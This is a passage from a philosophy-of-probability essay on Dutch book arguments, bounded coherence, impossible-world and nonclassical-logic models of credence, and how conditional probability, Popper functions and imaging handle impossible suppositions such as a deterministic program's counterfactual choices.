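| Peirce's Law 0.9 | Yes: it is true whatever p and q mean |
| "The sixth digit of π is 2" 0.1 | No: "π" could have named another number |
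| "31 × 47 = 1,457" 0.9 | No: "×" could have meant addition |

However, the last two excuses no longer apply if the person is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. Suppose she prices the conjunction of the axioms needed to work out 31 × 47 at 1, and "31 × 47 = 1,457" at 0.90. The bookie sells her a share in the axioms and buys a share in the equation from her, so she is down 0.10. Any interpretation that makes the axioms true also makes the equation true, so the payouts cancel and she loses 0.10. If the interpretation makes the axioms false, her share pays nothing and she may still owe 1 on the other, so she loses at least 0.10.

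The same book works for every theorem that follows from axioms she is certain of, because a proof uses only finitely many of them. With the right definitions, it also works for remote digits of π. So the argument again requires logical omniscience, since anyone who fully trusts the axioms is incoherent if they doubt any consequence, proved or not.

Mahtani raises a different problem. The sentence "There are at least two things" contains no non-logical words, so reinterpreting non-logical words can't make it false. If the bookie may use what he knows about the world, someone with credence 0.6 in this sentence counts as incoherent, although she seems merely to be very wrong. Mahtani suggests that the bookie should know nothing that rules out any logically possible world. This leaves "logically possible" unexplained, which she accepts because she isn't trying to define it. But the term needs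 explaining when the argument is applied to someone who cannot tell what is logically possible.

Mahtani's bookie, who doesn't know what the words mean, would also need impossible powers of deduction to know everything that follows logically from the sentences. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true under all interpretations.

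### Bookies with limited resources

Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker test. An obvious one counts a book against someone only if a bookie with limited resources could find it. Logical induction does this by limiting the computing time of its traders. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint about language models, limits the number of sentences in a book.

Let q be a list of prices, and let each world w be a payoff vector of zeros and ones. A trader buys $x_i$ shares in sentence i, where a negative number means selling, and may trade at most one share in total. The *exploitability* of q is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee:

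$$\mathrm{Inc}(q) = \max_{\sum_i |x_i| \le 1}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_i x_i\,(w_i - q_i).$$

This equals the distance from q to the hull, measured by the largest change to any single price. Dragonevskiy credits the equality to earlier work. The football student's prices of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.80 have an exploitability of 1/30, because a trader who spreads one share evenly over the three sentences makes a third of the 0.10 profit. The student can become safe by raising the first two prices by 1/30 and lowering the third by the same amount.

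The bounded version, $\mathrm{Inc}_k$, allows only books on at most k sentences that fit one of a fixed list of inference rules. A book on a sentence and its negation requires k to be at least 2, and a book on two sentences and their conjunction requires at least 3. $\mathrm{Inc}_k$ is the largest exploitability of any permitted group of sentences, so it never decreases as k increases.

The valuation described earlier gives 1/2 to each of three payoffs and 1/2 to each pair of them. No trader limited to two sentences can exploit these prices, because the prices of each sentence and its negation sum to 1, any two payoffs together cost exactly 1, and no payoff costs more than a pair that contains it. If the rules specify that exactly one of the three payoffs will occur, a trader who can use three sentences can make the earlier book by selling all three payoffs, for a profit of 1/6 per share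 traded.

For a fixed k, checking whether $\mathrm{Inc}_k$ is below a given threshold takes polynomial time. Checking whether the whole price list is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even when coherence is judged by ordinary truth tables, without any arithmetic. Dragonevskiy takes these complexity results from earlier literature and claims that the link between limited traders and levels of partial coherence is new. He concludes that any bounded agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level.

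Dragonevskiy also measured exploitability in four small language models, reading their credences from the probabilities of their answers to short questions. Before the first experiment, he had decided to abandon the programme if the median exploitability was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. Some violations were still large. For a sentence and its negation, one model had a median exploitability of 0.472 in one question format, where the maximum is 0.5, for a model that gives 1 to both or 0 to both.

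In later experiments, Dragonevskiy trained a model against traders limited to two sentences. When the training also rewarded accuracy, the median exploitability on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for a model trained on the task alone. Exploitability also fell on a three-sentence pattern absent from the training, although the theory had predicted that coherence would not spread to higher levels. Without the reward for accuracy, in some runs the model became coherent but uninformative, for instance by giving 0.5 to everything. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and Dragonevskiy kept the criteria he had set in advance in his own files instead of depositing them with a registry. These results suggest that training can remove some simple kinds of incoherence, but they have little bearing on whether incoherence is irrational.

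It seems best to give the bookie about the same resources as the agent, because any book he finds is then one the agent could have found and avoided. If he can prove theorems far beyond the agent, Eells's complaint applies and the book only shows that he knows more. If he is much weaker, he misses faults that the agent could easily have noticed.

With a bookie like that, the argument supports additivity wherever the agent can detect that two sentences exclude each other. It does not support certainty in theorems out of the agent's reach. It also does not show that the agent's prices as a whole must form a probability distribution, since they can pass every check the agent can make and still be outside the hull.

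This helps a program that has not yet worked out which bill it will take. Its list of worlds can still include some where it takes the 10, and it can spread additive credences over them. Once it has proved that it takes the 5, the list no longer includes those worlds, so ignorance no longer explains how it can assign values under the supposition that it takes the 10.

Not knowing what is logically possible doesn't justify the values from the earlier example either. Under the supposition in that example, the program gave 0.3 to an old 10-dollar bill, 0.3 to a new one and 0.4 to a 10-dollar bill of either kind. The program doesn't need a long proof to establish that a bill can't be both old and new. Any defense of those three numbers has to address how a bet on an impossible supposition would pay out.

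## What is left of the axioms if impossible worlds can settle the bets?

A bookie can exploit the program's values for the bills by selling it a share in "old" and a share in "new" for 0.30 each, and buying a share in "old or new" from it for 0.40. This leaves the program down 0.20. If the bill is just one of old or new, the program collects 1 and owes 1, and if there is no bill, nobody pays anything. But if the bill could be both old and new, the program would collect 2 and owe 1 in that case, so the bookie would no longer be sure to profit.

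A bill can't be both, but this program can't take the 10 either, so it isn't obvious that the list of ways to settle the bets should exclude such a bill. Adding impossible worlds to the list can make more prices safe, and how many more depends on which worlds one adds.

### From a line to a square

Suppose an agent prices a sentence φ at p and its negation at q. Classical logic allows only the payoff vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose hull is the line segment between them, where p + q = 1. Adding a world where both sentences are true, with payoffs (1, 1), turns the segment into a triangle that contains every pair of prices with p + q ≥ 1. Adding a world where neither is true as well, with payoffs (0, 0), expands the hull to the whole unit square.

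One set of weights that works gives pq to the world where both φ and ¬φ are true, p(1 − q) to the one where only φ is true, (1 − p)q to the one where only ¬φ is true, and (1 − p)(1 − q) to the one where neither is. These sum to 1 and give φ a total of p and ¬φ a total of q, so no bookie can make a Dutch book against any pair of prices. The number theorist with 0.9 in the twin prime conjecture and 0.2 in its negation needs only three of the four worlds. She can put 0.1 on the world where both are true, 0.8 on the conjecture alone and 0.1 on the negation alone. A bookie who sells her both shares for 1.10 no longer has a guaranteed profit, because he has to pay her 2 if both are true.

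The same thing happens with longer lists of sentences. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, gives a recipe that also works for the football student, who priced a home win at 0.30, a draw at 0.40 and "the home team does not lose" at 0.80:

- 0.30 goes to a world where all three sentences are true.
- 0.10 goes to a world where only "draw" and "does not lose" are true.
- 0.40 goes to a world where only "does not lose" is true.
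- 0.20 goes to a world where none of them is true.

In the world with weight 0.40, the home team does not lose, but it does not win or draw either. The recipe needs only n + 1 worlds for n sentences, whatever the prices.

Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, get the same result in a formal logic of knowledge and probability. Each of their impossible worlds comes with an arbitrary list of the sentences that are true there, so the only constraint left on a sentence's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. They compare this with another way of modelling limited reasoners, which lists the sentences an agent is aware of. In that approach, equivalent sentences are always equally probable, though an unaware agent may not know it. That is reasonable for an objective probability. But if the probability is meant to be the agent's own opinion, Halpern and Pucella think it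 should be able to differ between equivalent sentences, as impossible worlds allow.

An agent like this still satisfies additivity over sets of worlds, because its weights over worlds are an ordinary probability distribution and the weights of two sets that don't overlap still add up. But it has lost the usual link between sets of worlds and sentences. In classical logic, ¬φ is true in exactly the worlds where φ is not, and φ ∨ ψ is true in exactly the worlds where at least one of φ and ψ is. When the worlds are unrestricted, neither of these has to hold.

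This suggests that the program should calculate its expected payoff by multiplying the weight of each world by the payoff in that world and adding the results. It got 4 or 6 dollars depending on how it described the bills because it added the values of sentences, and a sum over worlds doesn't depend on the description. Suppose it gives weight 0.2 to a world where it gets one 10-dollar bill that is both old and new, 0.1 to a world where it gets an ordinary old one, 0.1 to a world where it gets an ordinary new one, and 0.6 to getting nothing. Its values are then 0.3 for getting an old bill, 0.3 for a new bill and 0.4 for a bill of either kind, and its expected payoff is 4 dollars. Adding the values for old and new gave 6 dollars because it counted the bill that is both old and new twice.

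However, this only works if every world has a definite payoff. The valuation that gave 1/2 to each of the payoffs $6, $7 and $8, and 1/2 to each pair, is the average of a world where all three payoff sentences are true and a world where none are. If the program gets all three amounts in the first world, it gets $21, and the puzzling expectation of $10.50 is correct. But if it gets a single payment that is 6, 7 and 8 dollars at once, that world has no definite payoff to multiply by its weight of 1/2.

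### Worlds that obey a weaker logic

One can also let the worlds break classical logic but require them to obey a weaker one. One example is the *logic of paradox*, or LP, which tolerates contradictions. In LP, every sentence is only false, both true and false, or only true, ranked here from lowest to highest. A conjunction has the lower status of its two parts, and a disjunction has the higher. Negation swaps "only true" and "only false" but leaves "both" unchanged. In the setup Williams (2013) uses in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, a share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is only true or both, and 0 if it is only false. One sentence entails another if a share in the second pays 1 whenever a share in the first does.

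A contradiction in LP doesn't imply everything. Earlier, the program could argue from "I do not take the 10" to "either I do not take the 10 or I get 0 dollars", and LP allows this step. But LP doesn't allow the program to then add the premise "I take the 10" and conclude "I get 0 dollars". If "I take the 10" is both true and false, and "I get 0 dollars" is only false, then bets on both premises pay 1 and a bet on the conclusion pays nothing, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

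In LP, let T be "the program gets a 10-dollar bill" and N be "the bill is new". Getting a new bill is then T ∧ N, and getting an old bill is T ∧ ¬N.

| Weight | T | N | New bill | Old bill | New or old | New and old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | true | both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | true | true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | true | false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | false | false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
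| **Value** | | | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

The program's three numbers are an average of LP worlds, so they are safe. They also obey a law:

$$V(\varphi) + V(\psi) = V(\varphi \vee \psi) + V(\varphi \wedge \psi).$$

For the bills, this is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.4 + 0.2. The *sum law* holds in each world because a conjunction pays when both of its parts do, and a disjunction pays when at least one does. So the shares on each side pay 0 in total if neither φ nor ψ pays, 1 if exactly one does, and 2 if both do. Averaging over worlds preserves the equation.

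Subadditivity follows, since V(φ ∧ ψ) is never negative. Ordinary additivity follows only where V(φ ∧ ψ) is 0. Williams points out that the usual additivity axiom, which applies to inconsistent pairs, is empty in LP because LP has no such pairs. In a world where every basic sentence is both true and false, so is every sentence built from them. Every share pays 1 in that world, so an agent who prices every sentence at 1 is also safe. LP's version of coherence therefore excludes very little.

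### Which laws survive, and when

Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, proved a general version of the Dutch book argument and used it to find counterparts of probability functions for modal, intuitionistic and paraconsistent logics. (A paraconsistent logic is one, like LP, where contradictions don't imply everything.) Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022), in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books*, state a version of his theorem for a language with finitely many basic sentences. It has three conditions:

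- Every share pays either 0 or 1.
- A conjunction pays 1 exactly when both of its parts do, and a disjunction pays 0 exactly when both of its parts do.
- φ entails ψ exactly when, in every world, ψ pays at least as much as φ.

Under these conditions, a valuation is safe if and only if it obeys the sum law, assigns 1 to logical truths and 0 to sentences that entail everything, and never assigns a sentence a higher value than a sentence it entails. Logical truth and entailment here are those of the weaker logic.

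It is easy to check that averages of worlds obey these laws. The harder part is showing that any valuation that obeys them is an average of worlds. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, adapts a construction by the mathematician Gustave Choquet. Suppose V gives some sentence α a value strictly between 0 and 1. By the sum law,

$$V(\varphi) = V(\varphi \wedge \alpha) + \big[V(\varphi \vee \alpha) - V(\alpha)\big].$$

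Dividing the first term by V(α) gives a new valuation where α has value 1. Dividing the bracket by 1 − V(α) gives one where α has value 0. Both obey the same laws as V, and V is their average with weights V(α) and 1 − V(α). Each can then be split again on another sentence. Only finitely many sentences differ in what they pay, so the splitting ends with valuations that give every sentence 0 or 1, and those valuations are worlds. The first half of each split is the ratio formula for supposing α. The second half serves as the supposition that α is false, without using negation.

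The sum law does not depend on how negation behaves. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Childers, Majer and Milne 2021) uses a logic with four statuses to describe laboratory reports. A lab can report that a claim is true or that it is false, but its equipment can also break down and give no result, or malfunction and give contradictory ones. Bets on a claim and its negation can then pay out on either one, both or neither, so the price of one does not constrain the price of the other. But "and" and "or" still satisfy the second condition, so the prices of two claims, their conjunction and their disjunction must still obey the sum law.

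The sum law can fail when "or" behaves differently. Williams describes a colour swatch called Patchy, which is on the border between red and orange. On one theory of vagueness, *supervaluationism*, a sentence is true only if it is true wherever one reasonably draws the border. "Patchy is red" fails this test and so does "Patchy is not red", but "Patchy is red or not red" passes. If only sentences that pass are worth 1, the left side of the sum law is 0 and the right side is 1. Paris showed that the safe valuations in this logic are the *Dempster–Shafer belief functions*, a known generalization of probabilities. For two sentences they satisfy

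$$V(\varphi \vee \psi) \ge V(\varphi) + V(\psi) - V(\varphi \wedge \psi).$$

A disjunction can now be worth more than the sum of its parts. The football student's 0.80 for "the home team does not lose" would be safe with a weight of 0.1 on a world where that sentence is true but neither a win nor a draw is. The program's 0.4 for "old or new" would not be safe unless the program gave some value to a bill that is both. LP worlds can therefore justify the program's value for a disjunction, which is too low by the probability axioms, and supervaluationist worlds can justify the student's, which is too high.

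In logics with degrees of truth, a share can pay any amount from 0 to 1. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, extends Paris's method to logics where the truth values themselves obey the sum law, which according to Milne include several well-known fuzzy logics. Steeger reports that Kühr and Mundici applied their 2007 theorem to any logic whose connectives are continuous operations on the numbers from 0 to 1. The theorem requires every world to assign a payoff to every sentence. One still has to work out which laws describe the hull for each logic.

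### What does a share in a contradiction pay?

If a sentence is both true and false, the usual rule for shares requires the bookie to pay 1 and to pay nothing. The LP example got around this by paying in full, but Williams also considers paying nothing or paying half, with the same three statuses and the same tables:

| Payment for the middle status | Payoffs for φ and ¬φ in that case | Safe prices p and q |
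|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | p + q ≥ 1 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | p + q ≤ 1 |
| 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | p + q = 1 |

The number theorist's 0.9 and 0.2 are safe only under the first rule. So to determine which prices are safe, we need to know what the bets pay in the impossible worlds as well as which impossible worlds are on the list.

Williams chooses the payment by asking how confident an omniscient agent would be in a sentence with that status. Paying nothing fits a sentence that is neither true nor false, and paying half fits one that is half true. Gil Sanchez and colleagues aren't convinced that an omniscient agent should have confidence 1 in a sentence just because it is both true and false. They also doubt that the usual notions of bets and Dutch books are much use outside classical logic. This seems a serious problem for deriving the laws of V from betting alone, because the choice of payment already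 determines whether V satisfies the excluded-middle condition.

Gil Sanchez and colleagues also found a complete set of laws for the half-payment rule, a problem Williams had left open. Under these laws, the values of a sentence and its negation must sum to 1, even though "φ or ¬φ" can have a value as low as 1/2. The excluded-middle condition is therefore different from certainty that φ or ¬φ holds.

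The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses these tables for paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true", but denies that the middle status requires any particular degree of belief. In that case, the share has no defined payoff. Steeger handles missing payoffs by having the bookie refuse the bet.

One can get rid of the bookie by measuring accuracy instead. Let the inaccuracy of a price list p in a world with payoff vector v be the squared distance between them. If p lies outside the hull and c is the nearest point in the hull, then

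$$|v - p|^2 \ge |v - c|^2 + |p - c|^2$$

for every v on the list, so c is more accurate than p in every world. This follows from the same fact about right angles as the earlier proof that prices outside the hull lose money. Williams examined the connection in 2012 and found the two results essentially identical for this measure. The accuracy argument is attractive for logical counterfactuals because nobody has to pay out on them. But it still needs a list of worlds and a number for each status.

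LP also seems to solve the problem raised at the beginning, that a valuation supposing A, "the program takes the 10", could not give 1 both to A and to every theorem of arithmetic. If we start with the actual truth values and change A from "false" to "both", other sentences may also change to "both", but under LP's truth tables no true sentence becomes only false. So A now has value 1, and every sentence that was true, including every theorem of arithmetic, keeps value 1.

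But "the program takes the 5" and "the program gets 5 dollars" were also true, so they keep value 1 too. The valuation adds that the program takes the 10 but removes nothing, which doesn't help a program compare the two bills. When the program supposes that it takes the 10, it has to give up some truths, and LP doesn't determine which ones.

### Elliott's objection

Elliott asks how to model the credences of ordinary people, who make logical mistakes. He argues that unrestricted impossible worlds are a bad way to do it, for two reasons.

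Suppose a person has credences only in sets of worlds that correspond to sentences. The recipe for the football student shows that, whatever those credences are, some distribution over worlds fits them. Elliott calls the model "a complicated way of listing" them, since one could just write down the student's three prices. The model also lacks the structure that standard theorems need to derive numerical credences from comparisons such as "rain is more likely than snow". These theorems rely on the assumption that if neither of two propositions overlaps with a third, combining each with the third preserves their order. If the person has no credences in the combinations, the assumption has nothing to apply to.

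Elliott's main objection applies if one puts the combinations back, as most theories of credence do. Suppose someone has credence 0.7 in "roses are red". Then she has credence 0.3 in the set of worlds where that sentence is not true. "Roses are not red" doesn't express that set, because it is also true in some worlds where "roses are red" is true. With unrestricted worlds, no other sentence is true in exactly that set either. The same argument works for any sentence in place of "roses are red", so on this model she has at least as many credences in things that no sentence expresses as in things that some sentence does. Elliott accepts that people may have a few inexpressible thoughts, but he finds it hard to believe that they have this many.

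A bettor could try to trade the missing proposition through a contract on a share's payout, but this works only if sentences about payouts have to obey classical logic, and then their prices have to be additive. Selling a share in "roses are red" for 0.70 is the same as paying 0.30 for a contract that pays 1 if the share doesn't pay. Elliott considers a related idea, that the 0.3 measures how strongly the bettor rejects the sentence, and objects that it doesn't extend to unions and intersections. Contracts do extend to them, since people can also bet on whether both of two shares will pay. But "both shares pay" is also a sentence, and an unrestricted world can make it true when only one share pays.

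One might try to restrict the worlds just enough to make everything expressible. Elliott makes the modest assumption that any three consistent sentences are true together in some world where nothing directly negates them. Suppose a sentence S′ is true in exactly the worlds where S is not true.

- If S′ did not entail ¬S, then S and S′ would be consistent, so both would be true in some world.
- If ¬S did not entail S′, then ¬S and ¬S′ would be consistent, so in some world both would be true and neither S nor S′ would be.

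Either case contradicts the supposition, so S′ must be logically equivalent to ¬S. It could be ¬¬¬S, but then the agent would never make a mistake about adding or removing six negations while perhaps making mistakes about two. The sensible choice is ¬S, and a similar argument applies to conjunction. Every world then obeys classical logic for "not" and "and". Some worlds can still mishandle "or" and "if", provided these aren't defined in terms of the other two, but the agent is infallible about a huge range of complicated inferences, which impossible worlds were introduced to avoid.

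### Keeping out the obvious contradictions

A natural reply is that people rarely believe blatant contradictions and mostly make subtler mistakes, so perhaps the list should include only worlds whose contradictions are hard to find.

It is difficult for an impossible world to contain only subtle contradictions if every world has to decide every sentence, by making either it or its negation true. If such a world breaks classical logic, some valid proof has premises that are true there and a conclusion that is not. Some line of the proof is therefore the first that isn't true. Its negation is true, but the line follows in one step from earlier lines that are all true. So the world contains a contradiction that anyone who knows where to look can find in a single step.

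Worlds with subtle contradictions therefore have to leave some sentences undecided. Suppose this is allowed, and the only other rule is that nobody can derive a contradiction from the sentences true in a world in fewer than, say, 100 steps. If k sentences together lead to a contradiction in fewer than 100 steps, no world makes all of them true, so a safe agent's prices for them sum to at most k − 1. If every pair of sentences in a group leads to a contradiction that quickly, at most one sentence in the group is true in any world, so the prices for the group sum to at most 1.

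This rule is enough to expose the program to a sure loss, because any two of "old bill", "new bill" and "nothing" obviously exclude each other. A bookie can sell it all three shares for 1.20 and will never pay back more than 1. But the rule doesn't restore additivity, since "it gets a bill, old or new" can be true at a world where neither "old bill" nor "new bill" is. The program could give 0.1 to an old bill, 0.1 to a new one, 0.4 to "old or new" and 0.6 to nothing without facing a sure loss.

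For the supposition that the program takes the 10, there is a simpler list of worlds. Each world on it makes the supposition and the axioms of arithmetic true, obeys every truth table, and goes wrong only in some step of the calculation that shows which bill the code leads to. Such a world is impossible, and by the argument above it contains a one-step contradiction, but none that involves only "and", "or" and "not". If only these worlds settle the bets, the hull contains only probability functions, so V_A must be additive.

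So the impossibility of the supposition is not enough to justify the program's numbers for the bills. That would also require a reason why taking the 10 should make a bill both old and new. A supposition like "it is raining and it is not raining" is different, because every world where it is true breaks a truth table.

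## Do the usual rules for supposing something cover impossible suppositions?

One way to get values under the supposition that the program takes the 10 is to choose a list of impossible worlds. Another is to start from a general rule for supposing things and check whether it still works when the supposition is impossible. The general rules philosophers mostly use are the ratio formula, Popper functions and imaging.

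### The ratio formula

An urn holds 100 white balls, 80 green ones and 20 red ones, and someone draws a ball at random. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2021), in *Dutch Book against Lewis*, ask how confident one should be that if the ball is not white, it is green. The ratio formula,

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)},$$

gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This looks right, since 80 of the 100 balls that aren't white are green.

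Now let A be "the program takes the 10". Once the program has refuted A, the formula gives 0/0. Some logicians give every B the value 1 in this case. Pfeifer (2019), in *Probability Logic*, objects that B and ¬B then both get 1, although their values should sum to 1.

Leaving the value undefined has odd effects too. If someone is certain that the sun will shine in Vienna, the ratio formula makes the probability of sunshine either 1 or undefined under every supposition, however drastic. But Pfeifer reports that people in experiments drew no conclusion about "if A, then B" even when they were certain of B. The formula also doesn't help the program, which assigns probability 1 to getting 5 dollars and has to work out what it would have got otherwise.

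Probability 0 does not always mean impossibility. *Applying Popper's Probability* (2014) contrasts a contradiction with a random point on a sphere landing on the equator, which has probability 0 but could happen. If it did, the point would seem to have an even chance of being in the western half, but the ratio formula again gives 0/0. For reasons like this, some philosophers treat conditional probability as basic. According to *Conditional Probabilities* (2019), they hold that the ratio formula at best matches the true values where it is defined.

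### Popper functions

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote axioms for conditional probability as a basic notion. A Popper function gives a number P(B | A) to every pair of sentences, even when A has probability 0. *Uncertainty measures* (2021) lists five rules, which in words and symbols amount to this:

- P(B | A) is between 0 and 1, and P(A | A) = 1.
- If P(A | B) and P(B | A) are both 1, every sentence has the same value given A as given B.
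- If at least one sentence has a value below 1 given A, then P(¬B | A) = 1 − P(B | A) for every B.
- P(A ∧ B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | A ∧ C).
- P(A ∧ B | C) ≤ P(B | C).

The unconditional probability of a sentence is its value given a tautology.

Let K be a contradiction, X ∧ ¬X. By the first rule, P(K | K) = 1. By the product rule, P(K | K) is P(X | K) times a number that is at most 1, so P(X | K) = 1. By the last rule, P(¬X | K) is at least P(K | K), so it is also 1. If any sentence had a value below 1 given K, the values of X and ¬X given K would sum to 1, but they sum to 2. So every sentence has value 1 given K.

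The program's supposition is not a contradiction of this kind, because it is true in some rows of a truth table. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) gives a version of the negation rule under which the values given A form a probability function unless P(¬A | A) = 1. Arithmetic proves ¬A, so if the program keeps theorems at 1 under every supposition, then P(¬A | A) = 1 and every sentence gets the value 1. If it gives up ¬A when it supposes A, it can have ordinary probabilities.

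One way to do this is with two probability functions in a fixed order. The first puts all its weight on rows where the program takes the 5, and the second on rows where it takes the 10. To find the value of B given C, the program applies the ratio formula with the first function if that function gives C a positive probability, and with the second if only the second does. If neither does, B gets 1. The resulting values obey all five rules. Given "the program takes the 10", the program uses the second function, so the values for an old bill and a new bill add up to the value for a bill of either kind.

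But the rules don't determine what the backup should be. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, shows that values given a condition of probability 0 have no logical connection to unconditional probabilities, because one can take these conditional values from one Popper function and the unconditional probabilities from another. So two programs can both be coherent and agree on every unconditional probability, even though one assigns taking the 10 an expected value of 10 dollars and the other spuriously assigns it 0.

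It is also unclear whether conditioning on A is the right operation. According to *Uncertainty measures*, the philosopher William Harper gave an account of counterfactuals by using Popper functions to let a reasoner take back evidence she had already accepted. The program could likewise use them to take back "I take the 5". *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* mentions a narrower use, by game theorists who allow conditioning only on what a player might learn during the game. The program will never learn that it takes the 10, so on that approach it has no values given A.

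### Imaging

The ratio formula deletes the worlds where A is false and rescales the rest. David Lewis described a different rule in 1976. *Imaging* moves the probability of each world to the nearest world where A is true, so worlds where A is already true keep what they have:

$$V_A(B) = \sum_w P(w)\, v_{w_A}(B).$$

Here $w_A$ is the A-world nearest to w, and $v_{w_A}(B)$ is 1 if B is true there and 0 if not.

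For the agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, the ratio formula gave 0.99 for harm under "I go right". Imaging gives only 0.00099 if, for every world where the agent goes left, the nearest world where it goes right is one where its circuits are intact and it comes to no harm. Imaging then moves the whole probability of going left, 0.999, to worlds without harm, so the value for harm is just the agent's original credence in going right and coming to harm.

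This is why imaging appeals to causal decision theorists, who choose the action that would have the best expected results if they took it. But if the agent is deterministic and its code makes it turn left, the possible worlds where it turns right are ones where a cosmic ray interferes or the code is different. Imaging gave the sensible answer by moving almost all the probability to an impossible world, where the same code runs correctly and the agent turns right.

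If only possible worlds are available and the supposition A concerns a fixed piece of code that runs correctly, there are no A-worlds for imaging to move probability to. One can either leave V_A undefined or read V_A(B) as the probability that "if A were true, B would be true" is true. If one takes the second option and follows Lewis in counting that counterfactual as true whenever there are no A-worlds, every B has value 1, as in a Popper function given a contradiction.

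If impossible worlds are allowed, whether the values are additive depends on which worlds receive the probability. Suppose the program assigns probability 0.5 to the 10-dollar bill on the table being old and 0.5 to its being new. If it moves each world's probability to a world where it gets that same bill, the values for "old", "new" and "old or new" are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If it instead moves the probability of the old-bill worlds to a world where the bill is both old and new, the values are 0.5, 1 and 1. The total probability is still 1, but the values are no longer additive, because those for "old" and "new" sum to 1.5 while "old or new" gets 1.

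The second choice looks wrong, because picking up a bill doesn't change its age. If "nearest" means changing no more than the supposition requires, imaging seems to favour additive values for this program, but it can't do so for an outright contradiction such as "it is raining and it is not raining". It is also unclear how to measure nearness here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as unresolved what makes one impossible world closer than another, and whether an impossible world can be closer than a possible one.

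Additivity can fail even for a possible supposition if several worlds are equally near and V_A is interpreted as the probability that the counterfactual is true. Consider a fair coin that nobody tossed. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all the nearest worlds where someone tosses it. It lands heads in some of them and tails in others, so this counterfactual and the matching one for tails are both false, and heads and tails both get 0. Sharing the probability equally between the nearest worlds instead gives heads and tails 0.5 each, which restores additivity.

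### Are all counterpossibles true?

Lewis counted every counterpossible as true because a counterfactual seems to be true whenever its "if" clause entails its conclusion, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. Proofs by contradiction fit this view. If there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Both claims belong to an ordinary proof that there is no largest prime, and it would be strange to call either false.

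Timothy Williamson, another vacuist, has to explain why "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" sounds false. He thinks people use a rule of thumb that usually works but fails for impossible suppositions. Roughly, once they accept "if A, then B", they reject "if A, then not B". If he is right, the excluded-middle condition on V_A may be the same rule in numerical form, applied where it doesn't hold.

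A vacuist counts both "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" as true when A is impossible. Shares in them then both pay 1, so the only safe price for each is 1. If a program prices them at 0.7 and 0.3, a bookie can buy both for a total of 1 and collect 2. Pricing both at 1 doesn't break the axioms for unconditional credences, because the two counterfactuals are not each other's negations. But if V_A(B) is the price of "if A, then B", vacuism forces V_A(B) and V_A(¬B) to sum to 2, whereas the probability axioms would require V_A to give them a sum of 1.

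Nonvacuists such as Daniel Nolan and Francesco Berto can answer the argument about primes by allowing an impossible world where p! + 1 is both prime and composite. They can accept both counterfactuals and still reject "if there were a largest prime, the moon would be made of cheese". Their best argument is that people use such distinctions when they work out what a rival logic or a false mathematical theory would imply without concluding that it would imply everything. Lewis's appeal to entailment also looks less convincing when the supposition is that some classical rule of entailment fails.

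For a nonvacuist, the share pays according to the nearest impossible world, so which prices are safe depends on which impossible worlds are allowed. If every supposition is allowed, almost no rule holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that a suitably chosen counterlogical can undermine nearly every principle about counterfactuals. For example, if we suppose that "S and T" is true although S is false, then "S and T" should have value 1 and S should have value 0. This breaks the rule that a sentence is never more probable than anything it entails. But the argument shows only that no single set of laws covers all suppositions. The supposition that a program takes the 10 doesn't mention "and" or "or", so it gives no reason to change how they work.

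Some philosophers take intermediate positions that would make the values more orderly. Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak argue that when a counterpossible isn't trivially true, its "if" clause changes the interpretation of some words, so that it describes something possible. One could then assign ordinary probabilities to what the sentences mean after the change. Barbara Vetter argues that counterpossibles can be false only on an epistemic reading. As an example of this reading, suppose the FBI had narrowed the suspects in the Kennedy assassination to Oswald and Jones before arresting Oswald. An agent could later explain why they questioned Jones by saying, "If Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones." This sounds true because it goes back to the evidence they had at the time.

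The program could likewise go back to the credences it had before it proved that it takes the 5. It would still have had some credence in taking the 10, so the ratio formula would give additive values. But these could be the values that made the other agent afraid of the right path.

### Bets with a refund

The ratio formula has its own Dutch book argument, which uses de Finetti's conditional bet. A conditional share in B given A, bought at price q, pays 1 if A and B are both true and nothing if A is true and B is false. If A is false, the seller refunds q.

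The argument works because one can build the same payoffs from ordinary shares. Lewis noted this equivalence in a passage that McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, quote. A share in A ∧ B together with q shares in ¬A pays 1 if A and B are true, nothing if A is true and B is false, and q if A is false. An agent whose ordinary prices obey the axioms values this package at P(A ∧ B) + q(1 − P(A)). For that to equal q, we need

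$$q\,P(A) = P(A \wedge B),$$

which is the ratio formula if P(A) is positive.

Suppose someone pays 0.875 for a conditional share in "green" given "not white", instead of 0.80. The bookie sells her one. He also buys a share in "green" from her for 0.40, and 0.875 shares in "white" for 0.4375. She is down 0.0375, and the payouts cancel whichever ball comes out. In general, the guaranteed loss on one conditional share is

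$$P(A)\,\bigl|\,q - P(B \mid A)\,\bigr|,$$

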